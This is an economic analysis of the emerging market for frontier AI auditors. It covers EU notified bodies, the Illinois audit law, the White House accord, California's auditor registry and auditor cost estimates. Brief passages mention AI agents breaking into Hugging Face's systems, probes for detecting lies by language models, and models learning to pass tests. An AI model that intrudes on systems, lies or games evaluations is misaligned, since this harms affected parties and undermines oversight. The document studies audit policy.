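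That last condition caused a rush of applications, even though the extension gave notified bodies more time to assess them. Manufacturers filed about 5,600 applications between February and June 2024, equal to more than a quarter of all earlier applications. Between October 2024 and February 2025, the total rose by only about 450.

Extending the deadline also hurt certifiers that had hired early. Team-NB (2025) complained that frequent changes and extensions leave manufacturers unevenly prepared, which makes assessments more expensive and threatens certifiers' finances. Team-NB represents certifiers, who would like predictable demand, but the complaint is plausible because a certifier that hired reviewers for a 2024 deadline had to pay them while clients with more time put off their applications.

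More than half of device companies in the EU have cut their product ranges to cope with the new rules, according to an EY study for the Commission that RAPS describes. There is less evidence on fees than on waiting times, so it is hard to say how many products were dropped because certificates became too expensive and how many because they took too long. In May 2026 the Commission tried to deal with the delays by setting new time limits for assessments, with rules for when the clock stops (Eglovitch, 2026, *European Commission publishes implementing regulation on conformity assessments by notified bodies*).

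### Slow authorisation did more harm than higher costs

Higher fixed costs and slow authorisation can both leave a market with too few firms, but a shortage caused by slow authorisation is temporary. If the new requirements had made it unprofitable for more than about 20 notified bodies to operate, the number should have stayed near 20. Instead it rose every year as the authorities worked through the applications, and it has levelled off at 52, close to the old total, even though the requirements for clinicians and surprise visits still applied. Most of the early shortage must therefore have come from the wait for authorisation.

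Higher costs drove out fewer certifiers than they might have, because manufacturers had to buy certificates. Suppose each notified body has fixed costs of €2 million a year and earns €20,000 from each client after avoidable costs. It needs 100 clients, so a market with 3,000 clients can support 30 bodies. New rules then raise the fixed cost to €3 million. At the old fees, each body needs 150 clients and only 20 can survive. But every body faces the same increase, and no manufacturer can sell its devices without a certificate. If all the bodies charge €10,000 more, each needs 100 clients again and all 30 survive, because fixed costs (F in the threshold formula) and earnings per client (v) have both risen by half. If the higher fee drives away a tenth of the clients, the market can still support 27 bodies.

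The number of certifiers also fell and then almost fully recovered for laboratory tests, such as blood tests for infections, which are covered by a separate EU regulation passed at the same time. RAPS reported in 2020 that only 10 of the 20 bodies that certified tests under the old rules had applied under the new ones, and only three firms had authorisation. The Austrian National Public Health Institute counted 10 authorised bodies in early 2023 and 19 in February 2026.

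However, the new rules require certificates for many medical tests that manufacturers used to vouch for themselves, so demand for certification should have grown a lot. If about the same number of certifiers now serves a much larger market, each one probably needs more work than before to cover its costs. It is too early to be sure, because many manufacturers have until the end of the decade to get their certificates.

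The number of bodies is also a poor measure of how much work they can do. They issued about 66 device certificates a month between May 2021 and April 2022, and about 490 a month in the year to February 2026. The number of bodies only doubled in that time, so most of the increase came from each body issuing more certificates. Part of the reason is that a new body will finish few assessments in its first year. Five of the 52 had not issued a certificate for a quality management system by February 2026.

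Most notified bodies remain small. Of Team-NB's 41 members, two had issued more than 1,000 certificates by the end of 2025 and 33 had issued fewer than 300. The median member had issued 68. Few of the smaller ones could pay for a full clinical and technical team from so little work, but they don't have to, because they also sell other certificates, such as those for ISO 13485, an international quality standard for device makers. ISO 13485 certificates grew by 8% in 2025 (Team-NB, 2026).

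The lesson for AI audits is that costly requirements for auditors matter less if the law obliges developers to buy audits and auditors can raise their fees. But an auditor of frontier AI would have to recover the higher costs from a handful of companies, while device certifiers can spread them over thousands of manufacturers. Slow approval could also leave developers without an auditor when audits become mandatory. Any system that approves auditors in advance carries this risk, including California's auditor registry.

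### Which AI systems need a notified body

The EU is about to use notified bodies for AI as well. Its AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which are either parts of regulated products or have a sensitive use listed in the Act, such as choosing job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed these requirements and clarified who checks that systems meet them.

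| Type of system | Who checks it before sale | Start of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | A notified body, or the maker itself if it follows official standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring or credit scoring | The maker itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety-related AI in products such as medical devices | A notified body where the product's own law requires one | 2 August 2028 |

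Most of the listed uses therefore create no work for notified bodies. Even for biometrics, manufacturers can avoid hiring one by following official European standards, once these exist. Under the amendment, adding AI to a product does not by itself oblige its manufacturer to hire a notified body. If the law on lifts or toys lets manufacturers rely on standards instead, they can still do so, but the standards they follow must also cover the AI requirements.

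The clients will be companies that make scanners, medical software or face-recognition gates. There could be a great many of them, but they are not frontier developers. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models such as GPT or Gemini, and their developers do not need a certificate from a notified body. If a developer builds a high-risk system on its own model and the Act requires an outside check, the Commission is generally responsible for that check. The EU has given the work closest to a frontier audit to a public body. Certifiers are still interested in it. BSI (2026), a large British certifier with a notified body in the EU, included a section on certifiers' role in assessing general-purpose AI in its response to the proposed amendment.

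Academic lawyers have criticised the use of notified bodies even for ordinary products. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) reports their objection that private firms will be judging companies with which they have contracts. Device certifiers have the same conflict of interest. The EU chose to manage it by supervising certifiers more closely, while manufacturers continued to pay them.

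### Whether to invest before the duty begins

Few firms, if any, had authorisation under the AI Act by late 2026. In May, Team-NB expected the procedure could begin only in early 2027, once the EU and national governments had passed the necessary rules. On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, counted nine member states that had named both kinds of authority the Act requires, 12 that had done so in part and six whose position was unclear. Germany's implementing law passed its final parliamentary stage in July, and the TÜV-Verband, the German testing firms' association, asked the government in its statement *KI-MIG* to set up fast authorisation procedures.

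If authorisation takes as long as it did for medical devices, a firm that applies in January 2027 will be authorised between July 2028 and January 2029. Manufacturers need their certificates by 2 August 2028, when the duty for products starts. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported Team-NB's warning that a shortage of reviewers could "massively hinder" the Act.

The amendment lets notified bodies that already certify products assess the AI in them without separate authorisation, if their earlier approval covered certain points about independence and competence. But they must still apply for the new authorisation by 28 January 2028, and can use a single application where the product's law provides for one. This reduces the risk of another shortage, but it favours established certifiers, because a specialist AI testing firm has no earlier approval and must go through the whole process before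 it can earn anything from this work.

Postponing the rules makes it harder for certifiers to decide when to hire. The rules for biometric systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission had proposed a delay the previous November, but the EU did not publish the 16-month postponement until 24 July. A certifier that had hired a team costing €1.5 million a year in time for August would spend another €2 million on salaries before the new date. If the team then brought in €500,000 a year more than it cost, the firm would need four years to recover that €2 million. Waiting looks safer, especially to anyone who remembers the medical device deadlines, but if most firms wait, manufacturers will again find too few certifiers and ask for another extension.

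Certifiers can earn some money from voluntary work while they wait for mandatory work. In October 2026 BSI launched assurance schemes for biometrics, language models and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). A certifier that already has an AI team doing such work could later offer audits to frontier developers at a lower fixed cost than a new firm, but like the accounting firms, it would still have to hire people who can test for dangerous abilities.

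## The developers that must or have promised to buy audits

Demand for frontier AI audits comes mainly from the Illinois law, the promises to the White House and a European code of practice that calls for outside tests. The same companies appear under several of these, so adding up the totals for each would count OpenAI three times.

### Who must buy an audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. The state Senate had passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the law is very similar to those in California and New York, except that neither of those states requires an audit.

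The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to be audited if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue includes that of affiliates, which are companies under the same control. The total for xAI, the developer of the Grok models, therefore includes the revenue of SpaceX, which now owns it.

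The 10^26 operations include any later training a developer adds to an earlier model. A company that retrains somebody else's large model might therefore fall under the Act, though it is unclear from the Act whether the original developer's computing counts towards the total.

The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify in January 2029 and need an auditor by about 1 April. The Act requires developers to retain an auditor every year but sets no date for the report, so auditors can spread their work over the year more freely than the first DSA auditors could.

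### What the Illinois auditor must judge

The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. Section 10 also requires a public report with each new model, regular summaries of internal risks for the state's emergency agency, and honest statements about catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

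The Illinois bill limits the audit to section 10, so it doesn't cover the developer's separate duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the whole Act.

The developer writes the framework, so it sets much of the standard for its own audit, as online platforms do under the DSA. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail but does not have to test a model. If a framework promises that biologists will test every model before release, the auditor has to check that they did. It is less clear whether the auditor must also judge the quality of those tests. A modest audit under this law could provide assurance close to the lowest level that Brundage and colleagues describe.

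The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with frontier safety experts. An accounting firm could meet this condition by bringing in specialists. The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but not yet for frontier AI.

The Act forbids certain financial interests between auditor and developer but does not define them. It bars fees that depend on the audit's result, but it neither explicitly bans auditors from selling the developer other services nor requires the developer to change auditors, so its rules are looser than the DSA's.

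Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The developer may require them to read it on its premises and take no copies, which might save the auditors the cost of a secure room. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The lead auditor must sign the report, and it must name the people who worked on the audit, so a careless audit could damage their reputations.

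### Promises to the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all three. Later lists include SpaceX because xAI is now part of it, as *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) explains.

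The outside party must assess whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The developer again largely decides what those controls should be. Because the outside party can be an "auditor or evaluator", a group that tests models without examining how the company makes decisions could also qualify. The White House announced no way of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

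The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some that Semafor had reported earlier that day. According to Stan's list, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Some auditors may therefore start work before their client has settled the standards they will check. A company that hires an auditor in December could also meet every deadline without having a finished audit a year later.

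Anthropic named some of its evaluators before the deadline existed. In September it announced a deal with the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this work. Anthropic is paying Accenture, although it says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

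In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and had started talks with several other organisations.

Of these arrangements, the Accenture deal is the clearest case of non-government demand. METR takes no money from frontier developers, so a developer could arguably keep its promise to the White House by working with METR without becoming anyone's paying client. The $1 billion in the Accenture deal, which averages $200 million a year from each side, is not a fee. Accenture presumably expects more clients, since that would be a strange amount to spend on serving one developer. A deal this large may also make it harder for Accenture to show that it has no financial interest in Anthropic, which Illinois requires of its auditors.

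### Europe and Congress

Cooley groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws, which generally require developers to assess and disclose their own risks. Developers can also sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests.

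The code makes exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for developers that have looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception removes demand when evaluators are scarce. Illinois has no such exception, so a shortage there would raise fees and attract new auditors.

The code also applies to more companies, because the AI Act generally sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. But the model tests that the code calls for are only part of an audit.

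Congress has not passed an audit requirement. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Duball describes Congress as at an impasse. Two earlier Senate bills would not have required developers to hire private auditors. John Hickenlooper's 2024 bill would have directed NIST to write voluntary guidelines for outside assessors, and a 2025 bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have put the Energy Department in charge of testing advanced systems. Any bill still pending will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

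OpenAI called for a binding national framework with independent audits and mandatory government testing before release in a June 2026 strategy paper, according to The Decoder. That is more than Congress seems ready to pass. Of the two requirements, only the audits would create clients for private auditors.

### Counting each company once

All the companies that signed the accord meet the $500 million test. Google, Meta and Nvidia each earn more than $100 billion a year, and the other three earn billions. Computing use is harder to judge because developers rarely publish figures for it.

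A common rule of thumb is that the number of operations needed to train a model is six times its number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, less than a fifth of the Illinois threshold. One that uses 500 billion parameters at a time and trains on 40 trillion tokens needs 1.2 × 10^26, just above the threshold.

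Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, so the law would not have applied to it. The research group Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. Developers have generally used more computing since then, so the last column of the table is a judgement about 2028.

| Company | White House accord | EU code in 2025 | Illinois audit in 2028 |
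|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Almost certain |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Almost certain |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Almost certain |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Signed | Safety chapter only | Almost certain |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Likely |
| Nvidia | Signed | Not signed | Uncertain, as it mainly sells chips |
| Microsoft | Not signed | Signed | Possible if its own models are large enough |
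| Amazon | Not signed | Signed | Possible if its own models are large enough |
| Mistral | Not signed | Signed | Possible if it grows |
| Chinese developers | Not signed | Not signed | Possible, but hard to enforce |

Illinois will soon replace some of this guesswork with an official list of auditors' likely clients. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a yearly disclosure statement before they develop or offer a frontier model in the state, and the emergency agency must publish a list of those that have filed. Auditors will then have this list a year before the first audits. A developer that doesn't file risks a penalty of only $1,000 a day.

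### What a developer would pay

Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a developer skipped five yearly audits and each counted as one violation, it would owe at most $13 million, or $2.6 million a year. The hypothetical auditing firm charged $4 million for an audit, so paying the fines would be cheaper than buying the audits.

Few large developers are likely to skip the audit and pay the fine. The attorney general would have to sue them, which would attract publicity, and might treat the missing report as a separate violation. Still, the small fines give a developer some bargaining power over the auditor's fee. Makers of medical devices have much less, because they cannot sell a risky device without a certificate, while an AI developer in Illinois can release a model without an audit.

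A developer would pay far more to avoid a delayed release. Suppose it earns $10 billion a year and a new model would increase that by 10%. Each day of delay then costs about $2.7 million in revenue, or $82 million over 30 days. A voluntary scheme that Trump ordered in June allows the government up to 30 days of early access, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for that period in their release plans.

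If developers needed an audit before each release, a fast auditor could charge tens of millions of dollars. Neither Illinois nor the accord requires this, so the cost of delay now has little effect on fees. That cost might matter if an audit made government intervention less likely. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the Trump administration used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. A developer that feared the same treatment might pay a lot for evidence that officials would trust.

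### What could change the number of clients

The Illinois threshold stays at 10^26 operations while computing gets cheaper, so more companies should cross it each year. According to Levi and colleagues, New York's law applies only if a model also cost more than $100 million in computing. Illinois has no such condition, so companies that train large models for less could fall under its law but not New York's.

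Insurers could add clients by demanding audits from developers that are too small for the Illinois law, before covering them against legal claims. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Anthropic's share prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Investors and business customers are less likely to add clients, because they can read the report that Illinois requires developers to publish. They might push for deeper audits, and so might a law requiring an audit of every model, but this would increase the work for each client without adding clients.

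Federal law is the largest threat to demand. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its Act despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws. Some members of Congress have already tried to override such laws. Illinois will let a developer follow federal rules instead if they are at least roughly equivalent and include independent audits, which would preserve demand. But if Congress blocked state laws without requiring audits itself, developers would no longer have a legal duty to buy them.

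Mergers also reduce the number of clients. If xAI and SpaceX had stayed separate, an auditor might have worked for both. Letting developers use one audit for several purposes has a smaller effect. A developer that uses its Illinois audit to keep its promise to the White House is still a client, but it buys one audit where it might have bought two.

A reasonable middle estimate for 2028 is six paying clients: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceX, Meta and one of Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. The low estimate is three, if Congress or the courts remove the Illinois duty and developers stop following the accord. Those three would be Anthropic, which already pays an evaluator, OpenAI, which has called for mandatory audits, and one more developer that might keep buying audits to reassure business customers. The high estimate is twelve, which includes all eight American companies in the table and four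 others, either foreign developers or new American ones. Reaching twelve would probably require Illinois to enforce its law against companies with no office in the United States.

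## What it costs to become an AI auditor

An auditor of frontier AI would have to cover its fixed costs, mostly salaries, with fees from about six clients. The total depends mainly on how thorough the audits are and whether the firm can spread the costs across other business.

### Organisations that could do the work

The candidates range from small non-profits to contractors with billions of dollars in revenue.

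| Organisation | Type | Size or funding | Who pays | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit evaluator | 21–50 staff; donors promised about $17 million in 2024 | Donors | Tests models and reviews developers' risk reports |
| Apollo Research | Specialist in deception | 15–20 staff | Donors, when it started in 2023 | Tests models |
| Irregular | Specialist in cybersecurity | Raised $80 million by 2025 | Investors and clients | Tests models and defences |
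| Schellman | Security assessor | International firm | Clients | Sells accredited assurance, including for AI |
| Booz Allen | Contractor | About $12 billion revenue in 2025 | Clients, mainly the US government | Evaluates AI systems |

METR takes no money from frontier developers, so it does not sell them audits. The developers have given it free access to models and computing credits, which a commercial auditor might have to pay for. Donations let METR work on frontier AI without earning fees, but it has to keep raising money. Irregular's investors can also cover years of losses, though they will eventually want a return.

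The two specialists, Apollo and Irregular, concentrate on tests of particular risks. To do a full audit, Apollo would need people who can examine protection against theft, and Irregular would need biologists. Schellman, an assurance firm, would need technical evaluators. Desai, its chief executive, says assurance professionals know how to examine governance, internal controls and evidence, while technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them. She thinks an audit needs both groups and that neither is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

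The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants to help such organisations become auditors. It is a non-profit headed by Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, and it led the proposal by Brundage and colleagues. AVERI works on the standards and policies that auditors would need and does not plan to audit developers itself. Some of the proposal's other authors work at METR and Apollo, which could gain clients if developers and governments adopted it.

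Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialties. A firm could then qualify to audit cybersecurity without employing a biologist, which would lower the cost of entry. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could revoke accreditation, and its inspections would add to each auditor's costs.

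### Why deeper audits need more people

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, AAL-1 to AAL-4. They consider AAL-1 the best of current practice, though it mainly supports conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. Nobody can yet price AAL-3 and AAL-4 reliably, because they need new technology and new ways of working.

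Suppose a developer says that outsiders cannot steal its model. For a basic audit, two people might spend two weeks reading security reports and interviewing the head of security. For a deeper one, four people might spend six weeks checking access logs, interviewing engineers and trying to copy a dummy file. The basic audit takes 4 person-weeks and the deeper one takes 24. If an employee costs $400,000 a year and works 46 weeks, the basic audit costs about $35,000 and the deeper one about $209,000.

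A deeper audit also needs more kinds of expertise. Brundage and colleagues describe access to non-public information that can include a model's internal workings, its training process, records of how the company uses its computers, and minutes of its decisions. Someone who can interpret a model's internal workings may not know how to check whether a safety committee had real power.

Outside scrutiny of an AI company can cost little when its scope is narrow. METR investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. At $400,000 per researcher for a year of 230 working days, those 18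 person-days would cost about $31,000, not counting preparation. A yearly audit of a whole company would take much more work.

Audits also go out of date when a developer changes its model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to combine periodic deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra reviews after a new release or serious incident. An auditor working this way would need to keep specialists available all year.

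### Pay

When AVERI launched in January 2026, it aimed to raise $13 million to support 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year, including expenses other than pay. An auditor's costs could differ from a research institute's fundraising target, but this figure suggests that the $400,000 per person assumed for the hypothetical auditing firm is realistic.

Auditors have to compete for staff with the companies they audit. In 2025, frontier developers commonly advertised salaries above $300,000 for research engineers and also offered shares. An auditor cannot match the shares, and may have to ask new employees to sell any they own in a client. Some people will accept lower pay because they want to work on safety, which probably helps METR and Apollo more than a commercial firm.

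### Premises, computing and data

An auditor that reads sensitive documents at the developer's offices, as Illinois allows, may need little secure space of its own. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. But an auditor with its own tests for biological weapons knowledge has to store the questions safely, because leaked questions could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass.

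How much computing and data an auditor needs depends partly on what the developer lets it see. Goyal and colleagues studied this trade-off by training small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied the size of the probe, the number of queries it could put to the model under audit, and how many of that model's internal layers it could observe. They then compared how well the probes did at three tasks:

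- **Measuring unfairness.** The probe estimated how differently a simple model treated two groups of people. More queries and a larger probe helped more than seeing inside the model.
- **Catching a dishonest developer.** The probe had to tell whether the developer had reported the model's real answer or swapped in its answer to something else. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive.
- **Detecting lies by language models.** The probe judged whether replies from four models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, were lies. Seeing one internal layer made a large difference, while seeing more added little. Extra queries and larger probes helped modestly.

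An auditor can therefore sometimes make up for limited access by running more tests, but results from the second task suggest that money will not always solve the problem. When probes were tested on kinds of lies absent from their training data, more access did not always help, though more computing did.

The study measures resources in queries and probe size, so it gives no dollar cost. The largest probes had only 200,000 parameters, so they would cost almost nothing to run. Testing a frontier model on long tasks is more expensive. If an auditor gave a model 300 tasks and ran each one ten times at $30 per run, it would pay $90,000.

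That $90,000 is a variable cost that reduces the margin on each audit. The fixed cost is designing tests and replacing those that models have learned to pass, which the auditor has to do however many clients it has.

### Insurance

An auditor could be sued by a developer whose secrets it leaked, or by people harmed by a model it had approved. Fear of such lawsuits kept some smaller accounting firms out of large audits. AI auditors may also have trouble getting insurance, since Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have been asking regulators to let them exclude AI risks from policies. The same researchers suggest protecting auditors from some legal claims if they act in good faith and follow established practice. This should make insurance cheaper, but there is too little experience with AI audits to say what a policy would cost now.

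### California's registry

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Under one of them, AB 1405, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must be registered with the state's Government Operations Agency from 1 January 2029. The bill's text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered AI audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

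AB 1405 would probably cover an audit of a developer's safety framework under California law, but a biologist who only measured what a model knows would probably not need to register. It is less clear whether an auditor needs California's approval to check compliance with the Illinois Act, because AB 1405 exempts audits required by some earlier laws.

Registering requires little more than paperwork. Auditors must describe their methods, list any accreditations and keep the evidence for their findings for ten years. They must also state in their reports any important gaps in their access. The registry does not test auditors' competence, although the law requires each audit team as a whole to have the necessary skills.

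The agency will charge a yearly fee, which may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the agency estimated this cost at $5–10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. If fees covered all of it, each auditor would pay $25,000 to $50,000 with 200 registered, or $250,000 to $500,000 with only 20. The fee could therefore fall for every firm as more firms enter, which is unusual for a fixed cost. The state could also charge less and pay the rest itself, and the final law may be cheaper to run.

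The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary designation, "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the agency must set the criteria for the designation and decide how an auditor can lose it, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). These auditors may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, provided the fees do not depend on the result.

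SB 813 does not require any company to hire such an auditor. Under the bill, however, an audit performed to a recognised standard is relevant evidence if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, which gives developers some reason to buy one. Auditors could need the designation in practice if developers prefer those who have it.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 orders a legislative commission to study whether the state should create a framework for independent verification organisations (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI audits, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*), but the law requires only a study of feasibility and impact, including the cost to the state.

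### Would state rules split the market?

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, opposed SB 813 partly because California might depart from international standards that are still under development. It called a state scheme premature, since California had no general requirement for private AI audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) reports that TechNet, another industry group, pointed to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that developers could face incompatible definitions of good practice.

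Separate rules in each state would be expensive for small auditors. If each state's rules cost an auditor $150,000 a year in fees and staff time, four states would add $600,000 a year to its fixed costs, but its only clients would still be the same six developers. EY or Deloitte could spread that expense over much more business.

Supporters replied that somebody has to decide who is qualified. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that there were no reliable standards for deciding this. The committee's analysis found that the lack of such a framework was the main obstacle to requiring audits. Business groups had themselves complained that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent" and lacked professional rules. That obstacle would remain if California waited for the industry to mature before setting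 any rules.

Legislators accepted part of the objection and in August removed a planned state commission and its two tiers of safety standards from SB 813. The final law requires the agency to follow existing standards and accept audits done for similar requirements where practicable. That should limit duplication, though "where practicable" leaves the agency plenty of discretion. The industry was also divided, as OpenAI belongs to the Business Software Alliance but supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

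The Business Software Alliance also complained that SB 813 sets too few minimum qualifications. The law does not require an applicant to have done a minimum number of audits, hold a recognised accreditation or have outsiders check its methods. Such conditions would make the designation more trustworthy, but requiring past audits would shut out new firms in a market where hardly anyone has done one.

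A federal licence that replaced state approvals could avoid both duplication and uneven standards. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have a federal centre license verification organisations and require developers to retain one twice a year. Congress has not passed it.

### Why established firms can enter for less

As in the market for DSA audits, a firm that already sells assurance has to pay only for what it lacks. For AI audits, that is mainly people who can test models. California makes entry even easier for licensed accountants. They must register, but AB 1405 treats them as meeting its rules on independence and report contents if they follow their profession's standards. A new specialist firm has to set up procedures to comply with the state's rules.

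Established firms can also find other work for their AI staff. Desai describes a new service from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The service combines SOC 2, a common examination of how a company protects its customers' data, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Thousands of businesses might buy such a service, while about six need a frontier audit.

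Suppose an accounting firm employs eight AI testers for $3.2 million a year, and their work testing agents for banks and software companies earns $2 million after other costs. Frontier audits then need to bring in only $1.2 million to cover the rest of the team's cost. A specialist firm that employs the same eight people only for frontier audits needs to bring in the full $3.2 million, plus the cost of running the firm. The accounting firm saves less if its testers are too busy with other clients to do the frontier work.

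An accounting firm could also hire specialists by the job. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting and joint teams where no single organisation has all the necessary skills. This turns part of the fixed cost into one the firm pays only when it has a client. But two auditors might hire the same small group of biologists, so a developer unhappy with one audit could change firms and still get the same people's opinion on biological weapons.

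### Ties to the developers

Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work for METR. Researchers reply that their field has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models.

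California's rules allow auditors to hire a developer's former employees, but for 12 months after leaving, those employees may not audit work there in which they played a significant part. AB 1405 also bars an auditor with any financial, business or other relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence, which might include a marriage. The audit fee alone does not count.

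The 12-month rule applies to individuals, so a firm can usually assign someone else, though this is harder for a small firm. If a firm with 15 staff has two biologists and both left OpenAI in the past year, it may have nobody to check OpenAI's biological tests. It could hire a third biologist for $400,000 a year, pay an outside expert or turn down the client. A firm with 200 specialists would probably have someone available.

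Larger firms are more likely to have business ties with the companies they audit. AB 1405 forbids a firm to audit any system or process that it helped design, build or run for the client. Brundage and colleagues would go further than California by requiring a waiting period for people who move between auditors and clients in either direction. An earlier version of AB 1405 included a 12-month ban on auditors moving to jobs with clients, but the final law stops individuals from seeking or accepting a job with a client only while they are working on its audit.

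### From $2.5 million to $30 million a year

The low estimate covers only the extra costs for an established assurance firm that adds five people and does basic audits. The middle estimate is for a new firm with 15 staff, about the size of Apollo. The high estimate is for a firm with 40 staff, within METR's range, that aims for AAL-2.

| Yearly fixed cost, $ million | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
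| Staff, including ordinary office space | 2.0 | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| Secure premises | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Computing and data for developing tests | 0.2 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Insurance | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Registration and compliance | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total | 2.5 | 8.0 | 30.0 |

The staff figures have the best support. The team sizes in the middle and high estimates match real organisations. The cost per person is $400,000 in the low and middle estimates and $500,000 in the high one, which is close to AVERI's $464,000. The low estimate's team of five is an assumption. The registration figures are loosely based on California's estimate for its scheme. The amounts for premises, computing and insurance are assumptions, but errors in them affect the total less than the size of the team does. If everything except staff cost twice as much, the middle total would rise from $8 million to $10 million. Hiring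 ten more people instead would raise it to $12 million.

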